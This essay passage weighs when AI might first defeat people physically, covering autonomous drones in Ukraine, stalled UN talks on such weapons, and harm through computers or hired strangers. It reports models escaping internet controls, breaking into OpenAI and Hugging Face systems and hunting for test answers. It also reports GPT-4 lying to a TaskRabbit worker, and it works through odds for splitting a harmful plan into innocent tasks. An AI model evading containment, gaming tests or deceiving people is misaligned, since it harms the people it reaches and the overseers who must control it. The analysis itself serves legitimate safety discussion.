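Experts disagree about whether drones like the last three exist in any useful sense. Before the Zaporizhzhia strike, CSIS concluded that no weapon in Ukraine found, chose and attacked targets entirely by itself. McAuliffe says Russia has reportedly had one since early 2025. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Ukrainian specialists expect to need operators for years, partly because a drone that goes wrong on a long flight could attack its own side. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since only some of them count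 a drone as autonomous if it searches an area its operator picked. Secrecy adds to the disagreement, and Anews notes that outsiders often can't tell how much a person was involved in a given attack.

A machine without a crew doesn't necessarily make its own decisions. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the soldiers there had surrendered. In a similar operation in December 2024, people had steered the ground robots by remote control, and The Decoder's account gives no reason to think that this one was very different. If it was also teleoperated, it doesn't count as AI winning a physical fight.

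If the milestone requires software that finds and defeats a person who is fighting back, crowd work comes first. The earliest reported case is Chasiv Yar in 2024, a year after the 2023 date for crowd work and about 14 years after Yelp's classifier beat the crowd. If that report is false, the date is later. The order therefore reverses only if the older weapons count, and they least resemble AI.

### Whether a missile is a fighter

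People who expect a long gap reply that the claim is about an AI's own general ability to overcome people, which a missile lacks. A missile does one thing when someone launches it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the drone in NPR's test, called his products "just sort of calculators" and thought them no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of shells. He sells them, so he has an interest in reassuring people, but he is surely right about that.

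A human fighter can handle an opponent who unexpectedly goes indoors and shuts the door, puts out a decoy, or tries to surrender. But a homing torpedo chases the decoy, and a drone trained to recognise soldiers may be unable to recognise a surrender. According to the analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted by UNN, the software in current drones compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

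However, anyone who makes this reply should apply the same standard to crowd work. If a program as narrow as Yelp's classifier can overtake crowd workers, it's hard to see why an equally narrow weapon can't win a fight, in which case the fight milestone came decades earlier. If both milestones require a general system, the crowd-work date moves to 2023 or later, and no AI has yet won a fight. It's unfair to compare a narrow labeller with a general fighter, which makes a long wait for the fight look most convincing, or a general labeller with a narrow weapon, which does the same for the reverse order.

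The general fighter matters more for the safety question behind the claim. The danger of a homing missile comes from whoever launches it, and armies have centuries of experience with that kind of danger. Homing missiles give engineers no practice with a system that might turn against its operators.

Narrow weapons could still cause a disaster without any general ability. A thousand cheap drones that recognise human shapes would be terrifying even if they couldn't tell when someone was surrendering. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals, according to Anews.

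Autonomous weapons also show that governments may be slow to use the time a gap gives them. Countries have been discussing rules for these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drawing up an international agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako attributes the resistance mainly to the United States, China and Russia, which want to keep their freedom of action and their military edge. Governments may move faster on AI that threatens all of them equally, but this record is a reason to doubt that an *N* of ten years would give them enough time.

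### Harm through computers

The broadest reading of the fight milestone also counts harm that an AI causes without a robot or a weapon, as in Steinhardt's example of the misdirected nuclear guards. To cause such harm, an AI would have to act outside what its operators allowed, get into other people's computers or get other people's help, and use that access or help to physically injure someone.

AI systems have now taken the early steps. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. They also communicated through channels they had no permission to use. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible,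 and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and later brought in outside firms to check its account (OpenAI, 2026).

The models seem to have been trying to get a good score. According to Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face's data for the test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

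Nobody is known to have been physically hurt. Hugging Face stores AI models and data, so there is no obvious way that breaking into it could injure anyone. The same goes for the outside chatbot that one of OpenAI's agents reached in September.

Carreira's remark is only partly reassuring. A system that breaks into a company to improve its test score can do damage without being hostile, just as the drone in Zaporizhzhia didn't need to be aiming at the people it killed. This is speculation, but if the answers had been on a hospital's computers, the models might have broken into those for the same reason, and something there might have stopped working.

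Computer attacks have also caused physical damage, although people carried out the known ones. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, had destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Both attacks took expert teams months to prepare and required detailed knowledge of the equipment. Ukrainian engineers restored the power within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand.

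So the Hugging Face break-in doesn't show that an AI could shut down a power grid. Finding a weakness in one company's software is useful practice for finding one in another's, but industrial equipment varies widely, and much of it has safety devices that don't depend on the network. No public evidence shows an AI causing serious physical damage in this way on its own initiative. The argument that one will is an extrapolation from skills that are improving quickly.

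### Harm through people

An AI could also get people to act for it. Mechanical Turk already let programs hire strangers, who often did the work without knowing what it was for. Crowd workers mostly clicked and typed, but other platforms let customers hire someone to deliver a parcel or wait at an address.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers tested whether it could get a worker on one of those platforms, the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, to solve the kind of visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it lied and said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The task was harmless, and the researchers gave the model a good deal of help.

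An AI with a harmful plan might divide it into jobs that each look innocent. How worrying this is depends on whether the AI can recover from a failure. Suppose a plan needs five strangers, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing the job without becoming suspicious. The plan works about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the AI could make ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.67¹⁰). If the first suspicious worker called the police and they shut the AI down, its overall chance of success would be only about one in three.

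Customers buying labels are in the first situation, and a robot in a boxing match is in the second. An AI that works through strangers could be in either, depending on how often people report odd requests and whether anyone connects the reports. Human fraudsters already deceive many people, and the police connect only some of those cases. But criminals have had the same tools for years, and few have managed to get innocent strangers to carry out a killing.

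Persuasion can also do harm without any plan. Several families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with the companies' chatbots. The lawsuits mainly blame careless design, and the companies have disputed responsibility. If the families are right, these deaths are evidence that a chatbot's words can contribute to serious harm, but they don't show that an AI set out to overcome anyone.

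### Whether the fight milestone still needs a body

If an AI can hurt people through computers or hired strangers, there is little reason, as far as safety is concerned, to wait for one that can win a physical fight.

Harming someone is different from beating them in a fight. A man who cuts the brakes on his rival's car may kill him, but nobody would say he had won a fight. In a fight, the other person knows what is happening and has a chance to resist, and sabotage works best when the victim has neither advantage. Counting sabotage therefore replaces the fight milestone with a different one, which may well be more important but needs its own name and date.

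An AI could also break into a humanoid robot and use it to attack someone. That would be a fight, and the AI would be acting on its own. But breaking in would not teach it to stay upright after a kick, so the unarmed milestone would still depend on the skills that robot boxers lack. Using armed drones would take less physical skill. A general AI that took control of them would have both a weapon and the wider ability that a missile lacks, which would fully answer the reply about missiles. There is no public report of an AI doing this.

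Robot bodies matter more if the question is whether AI could defeat people in general, not just one person. AI systems run in data centers that people repair and supply with electricity, and an AI that killed those people would soon stop working unless machines could replace them. It might use pay or threats to keep them working, as human rulers have often done. Otherwise it would need robots that can do physical work, though not necessarily robots that can fight.

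The date when AI could first injure people without a robot body would be hard to establish. Researchers can test a robot boxer in a real match, but they can responsibly test whether an AI can injure people by sabotage only in a simulation, which leaves out most of what might stop it. The models of 2026 might already be able to do it, which would put the gap after 2023 at three years or less, or physical barriers such as a locked control room might still stop them.
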